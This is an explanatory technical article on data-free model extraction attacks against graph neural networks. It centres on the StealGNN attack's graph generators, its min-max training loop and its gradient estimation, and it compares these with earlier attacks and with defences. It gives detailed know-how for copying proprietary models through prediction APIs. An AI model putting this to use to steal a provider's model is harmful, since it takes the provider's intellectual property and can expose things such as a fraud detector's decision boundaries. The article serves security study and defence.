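# Data-free model extraction attacks on graph neural networks

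## Graph neural networks, query services and what it means to copy a model

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for graphs, which represent items and the relations between them, such as papers that cite one another, accounts that exchange money, or atoms that share bonds. It computes predictions by repeatedly combining the description of each item with the descriptions of its neighbours. Companies use GNNs to recommend products, detect fraud and predict the properties of molecules. Some sell access to a trained model without releasing the model itself. The customer sends a graph and receives predictions.

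Those predictions can be enough to train a copy. In model extraction, the attacker sends inputs to the private model (the victim), records its answers, and trains a second model (the surrogate) to give the same ones. *GraphIP-Bench* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of such attacks and the defences against them, gives examples of the damage: a stolen fraud detector shows criminals where its decision boundaries lie, and a stolen pharmaceutical model reveals laboratory knowledge encoded in its parameters. In the data-free version, the attacker has no real graphs to send, so they invent every one.

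### From a graph to a prediction

An attributed graph has $n$ nodes, edges between some of them, and a list of $d$ numbers for each node, called its features. The $n \times n$ adjacency matrix $A$ records the edges, with a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. The $n \times d$ feature matrix $X$ holds one node's features in each row. In Cora, a standard test graph, the nodes are 2,708 scientific papers, the 5,429 edges are citations, and each paper's 1,433 features record which words from a fixed dictionary it contains.

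Most GNNs work by message passing. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, set out the general scheme, in which every round has two steps:

$$m_v = \sum_{u \in N(v)} M(h_v, h_u, e_{uv}), \qquad h'_v = U(h_v, m_v)$$

Here $h_v$ is node $v$'s vector before the round (in the first round, its features), and $h'_v$ is its vector afterwards. $N(v)$ is the set of the node's neighbours, and $e_{uv}$ holds any features of the edge between $u$ and $v$. The function $M$ computes a message from each neighbour, and $U$ updates the node's vector using the sum of the messages. Each round can have its own $M$ and $U$, and training sets the parameters of both.

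The graph convolutional network (GCN) is a simple and very common case. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, defined one layer of it as

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\hat{A} H^{(l)} W^{(l)}\right), \qquad \hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}(A + I)\tilde{D}^{-1/2}$$

$H^{(l)}$ stacks the node vectors, with $H^{(0)} = X$. Adding the identity matrix $I$ connects every node to itself, so that its own features are included. $\tilde{D}$ is a diagonal matrix of each node's number of connections, including the one to itself, and dividing by the square roots of these numbers keeps well-connected nodes from dominating the rest. $W^{(l)}$ is the matrix of trained weights, and $\sigma$ is usually ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero.

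Take three nodes in a row, 1–2–3, where the outer two have the features (1, 0) and the middle one has (0, 1). With self-connections the nodes have 2, 3 and 2 connections. A node's weight on itself is then 1/2 at the ends and 1/3 in the middle, and each edge gets $1/\sqrt{2 \cdot 3} \approx 0.408$:

$$\hat{A}X = \begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 0.408 & 0\\ 0.408 & 0.333 & 0.408\\ 0 & 0.408 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 0.408\\ 0.816 & 0.333\\ 0.5 & 0.408\end{pmatrix}$$

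Suppose training has produced the weights $W = \begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$. Multiplying by $W$ and applying ReLU gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.092 & -0.092\\ 0.483 & -0.483\\ 0.092 & -0.092\end{pmatrix} \;\rightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix}0.092 & 0\\ 0.483 & 0\\ 0.092 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The two columns can be read as scores for classes P and Q. The model assigns the middle node to P, although the node's own features point to Q. If the node's two edges are removed, its weight on itself becomes 1, its scores before ReLU become (−1, 1), and the model assigns it to Q. A node's prediction therefore depends on its neighbours as well as its own features, and anyone copying the model has to reproduce both effects.

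Each additional layer extends the reach by one step, so Kipf and Welling's two-layer network draws on neighbours of neighbours. In a GCN, how much each neighbour counts depends only on the number of connections. *Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017) introduced GAT, which replaces these fixed weights with learned ones so that one neighbour can count for more than another. *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec, 2017) introduced GraphSAGE, which draws a fixed-size random sample of each node's neighbours and learns how to combine them.

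### What the models predict, and on which graphs

Node classification assigns a class to each node, for instance one of seven to each paper in Cora. Link prediction estimates whether an edge joins two given nodes. Graph classification assigns a single label to a whole graph, such as a molecule, so the model needs another function to combine all the node vectors into one. The survey *Safety in Graph Machine Learning* (2024) reports that extraction attacks target node classification most often, and most of the numbers in this literature are for that task.

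A model also works in one of two settings. In the transductive setting, it trains on the whole of one fixed graph, including the features of nodes whose labels are missing, and then predicts those labels. In the inductive setting, it must handle nodes or entire graphs that were absent from training. Hamilton and colleagues argued that production systems need inductive models because new posts, users and videos arrive constantly.

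The original GCN is considered transductive, and Veličković and colleagues warned that filters trained on one graph structure do not carry over directly to another. A trained GCN can still run on any graph whose nodes have $d$ features each, because the shape of $W$ depends on the number of features and not on the number of nodes. Its predictions on a new graph may be poor, but an attacker using invented graphs only needs the model to return them.

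Homophily, the tendency of connected nodes to share a label, affects both prediction and theft. Its measure is the share of edges that join nodes with the same label. Citation graphs such as Cora have high homophily. Graphs with low homophily are called heterophilic, and Zhao and colleagues include two in their benchmark, RomanEmpire and AmazonRatings. In the three-node example, suppose the true labels are P, Q, P. Neither edge joins two nodes of the same class, so homophily is zero, and the layer gets the middle node wrong because it mixes in features from the other class.

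### The query service

*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual commercial arrangement, in which a cloud provider runs the model behind a programming interface. Customers typically pay per query. They can see the model's inputs and outputs but not its architecture or parameters.

Services differ in how much they return. A hard label is only the predicted class. A soft label is a probability for every class, which the model computes by applying the softmax function to its final scores. Softmax exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials. If the layer computed above were the model's last, softmax would replace ReLU, and the middle node's scores of 0.483 and −0.483 would become a soft label of 0.72 for P and 0.28 for Q. The hard label would be P. Some services instead return an embedding,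 the internal vector that the model computes for a node before classifying it. Customers use embeddings as input to their own models, but an embedding also gives an attacker more information than a label does.

The query budget is the number of answers an attacker may obtain. It needs a unit, because one submitted graph can return labels for hundreds of nodes, and papers differ in whether they count graphs, nodes or multiples of a dataset's size.

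### Behaviour, weights and training data

"Stealing a model" could mean obtaining its behaviour, its exact weights or the data behind it, and the three differ greatly in difficulty.

Someone who sees only a model's inputs and outputs cannot recover its exact weights. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) explains why for ReLU networks. Multiplying a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the output unchanged, as does reordering the neurons. The same rescaling works on a two-layer GCN. If one column of the first weight matrix is doubled and the matching row of the second is halved, no query can distinguish the two versions, because ReLU preserves the doubling and averaging over neighbours is linear.

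An attacker's best possible result is a functionally equivalent model, one that agrees with the victim on every possible input. Jagielski and colleagues showed that, in the worst case, extracting such a model can take too many queries to be practical. They constructed small networks whose output is zero on all but a tiny fraction of inputs. Extracting these networks takes on the order of $p^k$ queries, where $p$ is the number of values a feature can take and $k$ grows with the width of the network. With $p = 256$ and $k = 4$, that is about 4.3 billion queries. They also recovered the weights of real two-layer networks, up to symmetries of the kind just described, but their method needs double-precision numerical outputs, which a service that returns only class names does not provide.

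Other attacks target the training data. In membership inference, the attacker tries to determine whether a given record was in the training set, and in link stealing, whether two nodes in the training graph share an edge. A surrogate does not contain the victim's training graph, though one that closely matches the victim can make membership inference easier. "Data-free" means only that the attacker starts without the data.

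Extraction attacks on GNNs therefore try to copy the model's behaviour. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish two motives. A thief wants a working model, either to stop paying for the original or to compete with it. An attacker doing reconnaissance wants a surrogate that makes the same mistakes as the victim, for instance to practise evading a fraud detector in private. The measure for theft is accuracy, the share of test items on which a model gives the true label. The measure for reconnaissance is fidelity, the share on which the surrogate and the victim give the same label, right or wrong.

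The two can come apart, as ten nodes with two classes show:

| Node | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label | P | P | P | P | P | Q | Q | Q | Q | Q | | |
| Victim | P | P | P | P | Q | Q | Q | Q | Q | P | 80% | |
| Surrogate 1 | Q | P | P | P | P | P | Q | Q | Q | Q | 80% | 60% |
| Surrogate 2 | P | P | P | P | Q | Q | Q | Q | P | P | 70% | 90% |

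Surrogate 1 is as accurate as the victim but errs on different nodes, so the two disagree on four out of ten. Surrogate 2 is less accurate but a much better copy, since it repeats both of the victim's mistakes and adds only one of its own. Two models that are each right on 80% of the items must both be right, and therefore agree, on at least 60% of them. Two good models of the same task therefore show substantial fidelity even if they were trained independently.

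### Attacks that needed real graphs

The first published extraction attack on a GNN relied heavily on real data. *Adversarial Model Extraction on Graph Neural Networks* (DeFazio and Ramesh, 2019) considers an attacker inside the victim model's graph, such as a social network, who controls a patch made up of one node and all nodes within two steps of it. The attacker rewrites the features of these nodes to look typical of one class at a time, which requires knowing how features are distributed in each class. The attacker also adds edges to connect every node in the patch to every other, so that these nodes outweigh the unseen ones further out. The victim model labels each rewritten patch, and the attacker trains a surrogate model on the results.

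The surrogates reached an average fidelity of 0.77 on ten randomly chosen patches of Cora, using ten rewritten versions of each patch per class. This took 70 submissions per patch, or roughly 3,200 node labels at the average patch size of 46 nodes. Fidelity was higher when the surrogate learned from hard labels than from soft ones, which DeFazio and Ramesh did not expect and could not explain.

They acknowledged that the set-up was unrealistic, because where people have hundreds of friends, a two-step patch requires about 10,000 cooperating users. They also considered adding nodes with no edges, each of which would be an independent query, but dismissed this as too suspicious in a live network. They left for future work the idea of learning from a separate patch consisting only of the attacker's own nodes.

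Wu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, turned the question of what the attacker knows into a classification. An attacker may or may not have some node features ($X$), some of the graph structure ($A$), and a shadow graph ($G'$), meaning a separate graph from the same domain. Eight combinations are possible, and they built an attack for every one except complete ignorance. The victim was a two-layer GCN that returned only hard labels. On Cora its accuracy was 0.816, and the surrogates did as follows:

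| Attack | Attacker has | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $X$, $A$ | 0.799 | 0.896 |
| 1 | $X$ | 0.798 | 0.825 |
| 2 | $A$ | 0.762 | 0.809 |
| 3 | $G'$ | 0.809 | 0.790 |
| 4 | $X$, $A$, $G'$ | 0.801 | 0.790 |
| 5 | $X$, $G'$ | 0.832 | 0.807 |
| 6 | $A$, $G'$ | 0.800 | 0.791 |

Attacks 3 to 6 targeted a victim model trained on about half of the graph, so the two groups of attacks are not strictly comparable. In Attack 5, the surrogate was more accurate than the victim, but their predictions differed on almost a fifth of the nodes.

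In Attack 3, the surrogate trains on the shadow graph and that graph's own labels. As Shen, He and colleagues (2022) point out in *Model Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks*, it never queries the victim. Its fidelity of 0.790 comes from training a similar model on similar data. A fidelity of around 0.8 on Cora, including DeFazio and Ramesh's 0.77, is therefore weak evidence of copying if the attacker already had good data. The same figure would be stronger evidence if the attacker started with no data and no labels.

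Shen and colleagues moved to the inductive setting and attacked GraphSAGE, GAT and the graph isomorphism network on six datasets. Their attacker submits a query graph of new nodes. In the harder variant, this graph has no edges, and the attacker first reconstructs plausible ones from the node features. When the edges were known, the service returned soft labels, and both the target and the copy used GraphSAGE, fidelity ranged from 0.884 to 0.974 across the datasets. Even when the service returned only a two-dimensional map of the nodes, meant for visualization, fidelity ranged from 0.707 to 0.936.

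These copies are much better, but the attacker also had a lot of data. The query graph contained 30% of the nodes in the same dataset, with their labels, while the victim had trained on 20%.

### What the data-free setting takes away

Wu and colleagues left the eighth case, in which the attacker has no features, no structure and no shadow graph, as an open problem. They doubted that such an attacker could link inputs to outputs. Jagielski and colleagues had also assumed that attackers who learn from a victim model's answers would have natural data, though they expected progress in generative models to remove the need for it.

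Zhuang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Secrets without Data*, addressed the data-free case with the StealGNN attack, in which a generator produces the query graphs. They argue that this is the realistic case. A bank that trains a fraud detector on transaction histories and customer profiles guards those records closely, and an outsider is unlikely to have a comparable dataset.

An attacker without data still needs some information about the victim model and the service that hosts it. The attacker needs the feature dimension $d$, because a feature matrix of the wrong width cannot be multiplied by the victim's weights and the service would return an error. The attacker also needs the number of classes, which determines the size of the surrogate's output. This number is the length of a soft label, but an attacker who gets only hard labels has to count the classes that appear and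 could miss a rare one. Finally, the attacker must know how large a graph the service accepts, whether features may be fractions or only zeros and ones, and whether nodes without neighbours are allowed. None of this is much of a secret, since a paying customer needs most of it to use the service.

The harder requirement is that the service accept a graph from outside. Some services answer questions only about nodes in the provider's own stored graph, as a social network might about its members. An attacker there cannot submit an invented graph and, like DeFazio and Ramesh's attacker, can only alter a few real accounts and hope nobody notices.

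## How the attack makes artificial graphs

If a service does accept outside graphs, the attacker still has to produce graphs that are useful as queries. Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, had already copied image classifiers using only images that a neural network, the generator, made from random noise. StealGNN takes the same approach with graphs, and Zhuang and colleagues present it as the first data-free extraction attack on GNNs. What is new in its generator is mainly how it handles edges.

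### Why graphs are harder to invent than images

An image generator only has to choose the pixels' colours, because a fixed grid determines which pixels are neighbours. A graph generator also has to choose which nodes to connect. A graph with 250 nodes has 31,125 possible edges, and any combination of them is valid.

Edges are also discrete, meaning that each one is either there or not. Attackers train a generator using gradients, which measure how a tiny change in each of its outputs would affect the loss, the number that training tries to lower or raise. An edge can't change by a tiny amount the way a pixel's brightness can, so there is no such effect to measure.

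The features and edges also have to be consistent with each other. In Cora, 81% of citations join papers of the same class, according to Zhao and colleagues, and papers on the same subject tend to share words. A generator that drew features and edges separately would produce neighbourhoods unlike those the victim trained on. Zhuang and colleagues list matching features to edges among the main difficulties, along with the variety of real graphs. For example, the average node has 3.9 neighbours in Cora and 36.8 in Computers, a graph of Amazon products that customers buy together.

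Finally, a GNN's predictions for connected nodes depend on one another, whereas an image classifier labels each picture separately. Wu and colleagues had noted that existing extraction methods could not be applied directly to GNNs because they did not account for graph structure.

### From noise to node features

StealGNN's generator first creates node features, then edges. The feature generator takes a random vector $z$, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and turns it into a feature matrix $F$ with $n$ rows and $d$ columns. The attacker chooses $n$, while the victim's input format determines $d$. With 250 nodes and Cora's 1,433 features per node, $F$ contains 358,250 numbers. Each new noise vector produces a new set of nodes, and training steers the generator towards graphs on which the surrogate's and victim's outputs differ.

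The last operation is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. For example, it turns 0.5 into 0.46 and 3 into 0.995. It comes from the image attack by Truong and colleagues, who used it because an image service may reject inputs outside a fixed range such as [−1, 1]. Their generator also used convolutional layers, which compute each value from a small window of adjacent ones. These layers suit images, but the rows of a feature matrix are in arbitrary order, so adjacent rows have no special relation.

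*Data-Free Adversarial Knowledge Distillation for Graph Neural Networks* (Zhuang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper with the same lead author, describes a graph generator without convolutions. Its system, DFAD-GNN, compresses a GNN into a smaller one when the training data are no longer available. The generator passes 32 random numbers through layers of 64, 128 and 256 units, and a final layer outputs every feature of every node at once. DFAD-GNN is not an attack, since it has full access to the original model's internals, and it handles only graph classification. It also sets the number of nodes to the average in the real training data, which an attacker without data would not know.

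DFAD-GNN took the dot product of each pair of nodes' feature vectors, applied the logistic sigmoid $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, and drew an edge wherever the result exceeded 0.5. The sigmoid exceeds 0.5 exactly when $x$ is positive, so the rule joins any two nodes whose feature vectors have a positive dot product. If features are negative as often as positive, about half of all pairs are joined, making the graph far denser than most real ones.

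### Edges from nothing, or from similarity

StealGNN offers three ways to supply edges. The simplest is the self-loop graph, in which each node connects only to itself. For a GCN, the normalised matrix $\hat{A}$ is then the identity, so a layer reduces to $\sigma(HW)$ and processes each node independently. A graph of 250 nodes is therefore equivalent to 250 single-node queries, and the attack avoids the problem of discrete edges because it has no edges to choose.

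Victim models may label such queries inaccurately. In *Dagger*, Song, Jia and Palanisamy (2026) gave trained GNNs real nodes with progressively less of the surrounding graph, and label accuracy generally fell. On Cora and on PubMed, a citation graph of medical papers, accuracy was occasionally lower with a partial neighbourhood than with none. Wrong labels are not in themselves a problem for an attacker who wants fidelity.

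Missing classes are a more serious problem. On sparse pieces of Cora, Song and colleagues found that a GAT victim returned its most common label up to 45 times as often as its rarest. Another architecture, APPNP, never returned one of the seven classes. Those results came from real nodes, and invented nodes are not guaranteed to cover the classes any better.

The second construction compares features. The cosine similarity of two nodes depends on the angle between their feature vectors:

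$$\cos(F_i, F_j) = \frac{F_i \cdot F_j}{\lVert F_i \rVert \, \lVert F_j \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. StealGNN draws an edge between two nodes when their similarity exceeds a threshold $\tau$. This rule has no parameters to train, and it makes neighbours resemble each other, as they do in a citation graph.

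Suppose the feature generator has produced four nodes with two features each: node 1 is (0.8, 0.6), node 2 is (0.3, 0.4), node 3 is (−0.6, 0.8) and node 4 is (0.4, −0.3). Their lengths are 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.5. For nodes 1 and 2 the dot product is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, and dividing by 1 × 0.5 gives a cosine of 0.96. The six pairs come out as follows:

| Pair | Dot product | Cosine | $\tau = 0.1$ | $\tau = 0.5$ |
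|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.48 | 0.96 | edge | edge |
| 1–3 | 0 | 0 | | |
| 1–4 | 0.14 | 0.28 | edge | |
| 2–3 | 0.14 | 0.28 | edge | |
| 2–4 | 0 | 0 | | |
| 3–4 | −0.48 | −0.96 | | |

The lower threshold gives a chain, 4–1–2–3. The higher one keeps a single edge and leaves nodes 3 and 4 isolated.

The choice of $\tau$ can change the victim's labels even when the node features stay the same. Take the one-layer GCN with classes P and Q from the earlier three-node example. Its score for P is a node's first feature minus its second, combined over the neighbourhood with the GCN's weights, and a negative score means Q. Node 2 alone scores −0.1, so its label is Q. At $\tau = 0.5$ it is linked to node 1, whose own score is 0.2, and the average of the two is 0.05, so the label becomes P. At $\tau = 0.1$ node 2 is also linked to node 3, whose own score is −1.4. This lowers node 2's score to −0.54,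 and its label is Q again.

Because of the threshold, a small change to the features nearly always leaves every edge unchanged, so no gradient reaches the generator through the edges. The generator learns only from the direct effect of the features, and edges change as a by-product when a pair of nodes crosses the threshold.

### A learned adjacency matrix

The third construction makes the edges trainable by letting them be fractions. It comes from Fatemi, El Asri and Kazemi (2021), in *SLAPS*, a method for learning a graph when the data have features but no edges. The attacker starts with an $n \times n$ matrix $\tilde{A}$ whose entries are all free parameters, 62,500 of them for 250 nodes. Entries may be negative, and the entry for $i$ to $j$ may differ from the one for $j$ to $i$, so the matrix needs some processing before a GNN can use it:

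$$A_{fp} = D^{-1/2}\;\frac{P(\tilde{A}) + P(\tilde{A})^{\top}}{2}\;D^{-1/2}$$

1. The function $P$ makes every entry non-negative. In SLAPS, it is $x + 1$ for positive $x$ and $e^x$ otherwise. ReLU would also remove negative values, but an entry that fell to zero or below would then receive no gradient, and the edge could never come back.
2. Averaging the matrix with its transpose makes it symmetric, so that each edge has the same weight in both directions.
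3. $D$ is the diagonal matrix of row sums after the averaging. Dividing by the square roots of these sums normalises the weights, much as a GCN does.

Suppose a graph has two nodes, and $\tilde{A}$ has zeros on the diagonal, 0.5 from node 1 to node 2 and −1 from node 2 to node 1. SLAPS's function turns the zeros into 1, the 0.5 into 1.5 and the −1 into 0.368. Averaging the last two gives a weight of 0.934 in both directions, so each row sums to 1.934. After normalisation, each node has a weight of 0.517 on itself and 0.483 on the other.

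A denoising task trains the matrix. The attacker picks a random share of the entries of $F$ and sets them to zero, which gives a damaged copy $\tilde{F}$. A separate GNN, $H$, receives $\tilde{F}$ and $A_{fp}$ and tries to restore the missing values. In StealGNN, $H$ is a two-layer GCN with 512 hidden units, and the loss is the mean squared error over the set $I$ of erased entries:

$$L_{denoise} = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I}\left(F_i - H(\tilde{F}, A_{fp})_i\right)^2$$

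Edges help with this task when they join nodes whose features can predict each other. The attacker adjusts the feature generator and the matrix to lower this loss before sending the graph to the victim.

Fatemi and colleagues justified the task by hypothesizing that a graph that is good for predicting features is also good for predicting labels. This would be trivially true if one feature equaled the label, and they argued that it extends to features that merely predict the label well. Some evidence came from Cora, where a matrix trained by denoising alone, without labels, gave classification results 8.4% better than a graph that joined each paper to those with the most similar words.

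That evidence does not transfer easily to the attack. Fatemi and colleagues used real features, which carried information about real classes before training. They also needed the extra task because labels were scarce. With 140 labelled papers in Cora, 48.8% of the edges had no effect on the classification loss of a two-layer GCN. An attacker does not face this shortage when the victim labels every node of every submitted graph.

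StealGNN also trains the features on the denoising loss, so the loss can fall without the edges improving. If every feature were close to zero, erasing some would change almost nothing, and the loss would be close to zero whatever the edges were. The denoising loss alone would not prevent this, but the reward for disagreement discourages such graphs.

Zhuang and colleagues say the learned matrix produces more diverse structures than the other two methods. This may be true over the whole of training, since the matrix can represent any pattern of weights. But between updates it produces only one pattern, because $\tilde{A}$ depends on neither the noise nor the features. Two noise vectors drawn in that interval give graphs with different node features but identical edges, while the cosine rule would give each graph its own edges.

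### How large and how dense

Zhuang and colleagues varied the number of nodes per graph from 5 to 400 on Cora and PubMed. Graphs of 50 nodes gave satisfactory accuracy. Larger graphs tended to do better, most visibly on PubMed, and the main experiments used 250 nodes, about a tenth of the size of Cora. Small graphs also limit the memory needed for the learned matrix, whose number of entries grows with the square of $n$. SLAPS's version of the matrix ran out of memory on PubMed, where 19,717 nodes would need 389 million entries.

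The researchers varied the cosine similarity threshold from 0.005 to 0.11 on Cora and Computers. Low thresholds, which give dense graphs, led to less accurate surrogates. Above 0.11, almost no edges remained and performance fell sharply. They chose 0.1, just below that limit.

Zhuang and colleagues attribute the harm from dense graphs to how little they resemble real data. Averaging neighboring nodes' vectors is a more mechanical explanation. Fatemi and colleagues found that a GCN trained on a fully connected graph always predicted the most common class, because all nodes had the same vector after one layer. A victim that receives a nearly complete graph would also give nearly every node the same label, so 250 answers would hold little more information than one.

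The number of edges a given threshold keeps also depends on the number of features, $d$. If features were independent and had mean zero, the cosine between two nodes would be roughly normally distributed around zero, with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$. For graphs of 250 nodes, that implies the following average numbers of neighbours, shown next to the real averages that Zhao and colleagues list. OGB-Arxiv is a citation graph of 169,343 papers.

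| Dataset | Features | Real graph | Invented, $\tau = 0.005$ | Invented, $\tau = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 1,433 | 3.9 | 106 | 0.02 |
| Computers | 767 | 36.8 | 111 | 0.7 |
| PubMed | 500 | 4.5 | 113 | 3.2 |
| OGB-Arxiv | 128 | 7.9 | 119 | 32 |

These figures are only a rough guide because a trained generator's features are not independent, but they suggest that a threshold of 0.1 could leave almost no edges on one dataset and dozens per node on another. An attacker would do better to choose $\tau$ based on the number of edges it produces than to copy the value 0.1.

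The sharp fall above 0.11 is harder to explain. Zhuang and colleagues attribute it to a lack of edges, but their self-loop graphs have no edges between nodes, and on Cora those graphs produced surrogates about as accurate as the other constructions did.

### What a real service might refuse

The attacker can submit the learned matrix unchanged only if the service accepts weighted edges. Many relations have no natural weight. For example, one paper either cites another or does not, and a service that takes citations as a list of pairs cannot accept fractional weights. With 250 nodes, the normalised weights average about 0.004, so rounding to the nearest whole number would delete nearly all of them. The attacker could keep each node's few strongest edges instead, but the denoising loss did not train that graph. Even a service that accepts weights may add self-connections and normalise the matrix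 a second time, as a standard GCN does. A GAT, which learns its own edge weights, might ignore the submitted ones. If $P$ left no entry at zero, as in SLAPS, the GAT would then treat the graph as fully connected. Self-loop and cosine graphs avoid these problems because each edge is either present or absent.

The features are a problem for all three constructions. Cora's features only mark which words a paper contains, so a real row is mostly zeros with a few ones. A generated row has 1,433 fractions, about half of them negative if the generator favours neither sign, and practically none exactly zero. Fractional and negative values have no meaning as word markers. Song and colleagues make a similar point about blending the features of two real nodes, which they call meaningless for sparse, discrete data. The mismatch is smaller on OGB-Arxiv, whose features are averages of word embeddings and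 so can be fractional or negative.

A GNN can process such feature values, but the service in front of it could reject them with a one-line check or flag the sender as suspicious. Features rounded to zeros and ones would pass the check, but rounding would make them as discrete as the edges and remove the gradients the generator learns from.

There is one report of the generator failing outright. Song and colleagues used a hard-label variant of StealGNN as a baseline and noted that its original data-free form suffered from "prediction collapse", which usually means that a model gives almost every input the same label. They queried the victim model with pieces of real graphs instead, and did not say whether the artificial features, the edges or the training caused the collapse.

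## How the copy is trained from the answers

StealGNN trains a surrogate to give the same labels as the victim, and a generator to produce graphs on which the surrogate's labels still differ from the victim's. As the surrogate improves on one kind of graph, the generator is rewarded less for producing that kind, so training pushes it towards others.

### The min-max game

Zhuang and colleagues write the game as a single objective:

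$$\min_{M_S}\;\max_{M_G}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim N(0,I)}\Big[D\big(M_V(M_G(z)),\; M_S(M_G(z))\big)\Big]$$

$M_V$ is the victim, $M_S$ is the surrogate, and $M_G$ is the generator, which turns the noise $z$ into a graph. $D$ measures how much the victim's and surrogate's outputs on that graph differ, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the noise. The attacker adjusts the surrogate to make this average difference small and the generator to make it large.

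The victim in this attack returns only hard labels, so the measure of difference is the cross-entropy loss:

$$L_S = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P_i(y_i)$$

Here $y_i$ is the victim's label for node $i$, and $P_i(y_i)$ is the probability the surrogate assigns to that label. A node adds 0.33 to the surrogate's loss $L_S$ if this probability is 0.72, and 1.27 if it is 0.28. In two of the attack's three versions, the generator's loss is $-L_S$, so lowering it raises the surrogate's loss.

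The training procedure, Algorithm 1 in the paper, alternates between the two models:

1. The attacker gives the surrogate and the generator random starting weights.
2. The attacker updates the generator $n_G = 2$ times while the surrogate stays fixed. Each time, they draw new noise, generate a graph, work out how the generator's loss would respond to a change in its weights, and adjust the weights accordingly.
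3. The attacker updates the surrogate $n_S = 5$ times while the generator stays fixed. Each time, they generate a new graph, submit it to the victim, and adjust the surrogate's weights to lower the cross-entropy on the returned labels.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 until they have completed $Q = 100$ rounds.

The set-up resembles a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to make images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. A GAN's generator has a fixed target, the distribution of the real images, but Truong and colleagues point out that the target moves in model extraction, because the most useful queries change as the copy improves. The extraction objective also doesn't reward the generator for making realistic queries.

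### What came from image models

The idea grew out of knowledge distillation, which trains a small student model to reproduce a larger teacher. Researchers could already distil a model without its training data by generating inputs on which student and teacher disagreed, but this required the teacher's weights. In 2020 two groups, Truong's and Kariyappa's, adapted the method to model extraction, where the attacker doesn't have the weights. *MAZE* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2020) copied image classifiers with 30 million queries each, and the copies reached 91% to 99% of the victims' accuracy on four datasets.

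The two groups disagree about how well the method in *MAZE* works. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Kariyappa and colleagues reported a copy with 89.85% accuracy. Truong and colleagues got only 45.6% when they tried to reproduce the attack from the paper, and they note that Kariyappa's group declined to share its code. Their own attack produced a copy with 88.1% accuracy, using 20 million queries to a victim model with 95.5% accuracy.

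Truong and colleagues attribute much of their attack's success to its loss, which adds up the absolute differences between the victim's and the copy's scores before softmax. They reconstructed these scores from the probabilities. *MAZE* instead compared the probabilities themselves using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, whose gradients shrink as the copy approaches the victim, leaving the generator with little to learn from. When Truong and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence in their own attack, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88.1% to 76.7%. StealGNN can't use their loss because a hard label doesn't contain enough information to reconstruct the scores.

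Both groups also had to deal with the missing gradients of the victim. These don't matter for training the surrogate. The victim's answers don't depend on the surrogate's weights, so the attacker can treat them as constants, as in ordinary training on labelled data. But when the generator changes a graph, both models' outputs can change. By the chain rule, the gradient the generator needs is a product:

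$$\frac{\partial L_G}{\partial \theta_G} = \frac{\partial L_G}{\partial G} \times \frac{\partial G}{\partial \theta_G}$$

$L_G$ is the generator's loss, $\theta_G$ its weights and $G$ the graph. The attacker owns the generator, so can compute the second factor exactly. The first factor depends partly on the victim's weights, which the attacker doesn't have. StealGNN presents three ways around this, called Types I, II and III.

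### Type I: estimating the gradient with extra queries

In Type I, the attacker changes the graph slightly in a random direction, queries the victim again and measures how much the loss has changed. This is zeroth-order gradient estimation, so called because it uses only a function's values and none of its derivatives. StealGNN uses the same forward-difference formula as Kariyappa and colleagues:

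$$\hat{\nabla}_G L_G = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{d\,\big(L_G(G + \varepsilon u_j) - L_G(G)\big)}{\varepsilon}\; u_j$$

Each $u_j$ is a random direction of length 1, $\varepsilon$ is a small step size, and $d$ here is the number of values the attacker perturbs. The difference divided by $\varepsilon$ is the slope of the loss in that direction. Averaging over $m$ directions reduces the noise, but each direction requires one more query. Zhuang and colleagues chose $m = 2$ to balance accuracy against the number of queries.

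Such estimates are very rough. Truong and colleagues used a single direction on images with 3,072 values each, so their estimate was nearly at right angles to the true gradient. It still worked because it always pointed at least slightly in the gradient's direction. When they reversed its sign at random half the time, the copy's accuracy on CIFAR-10 never exceeded 20%. Kariyappa and colleagues instead gave the generator the victim's exact gradient. This raised accuracy by 3.8% on average with reduced query budgets, but made almost no difference at 30 million queries.

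A generated graph for Cora has 358,250 feature values to perturb, far more than these images. An estimate from two random directions would therefore have a cosine similarity of only about $\sqrt{2/358{,}250} \approx 0.002$ with the true gradient. It would still point in a direction that increases the loss, provided the differences in the loss carry information about both models.

### Why a hard label defeats the estimate

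Both image attacks received soft labels, whose probabilities change slightly when the input changes slightly, whereas a hard label usually stays the same. *DisGUIDE* (Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues, 2023) describes returning only the top label as a simple defence against attacks that rely on small changes in confidence.

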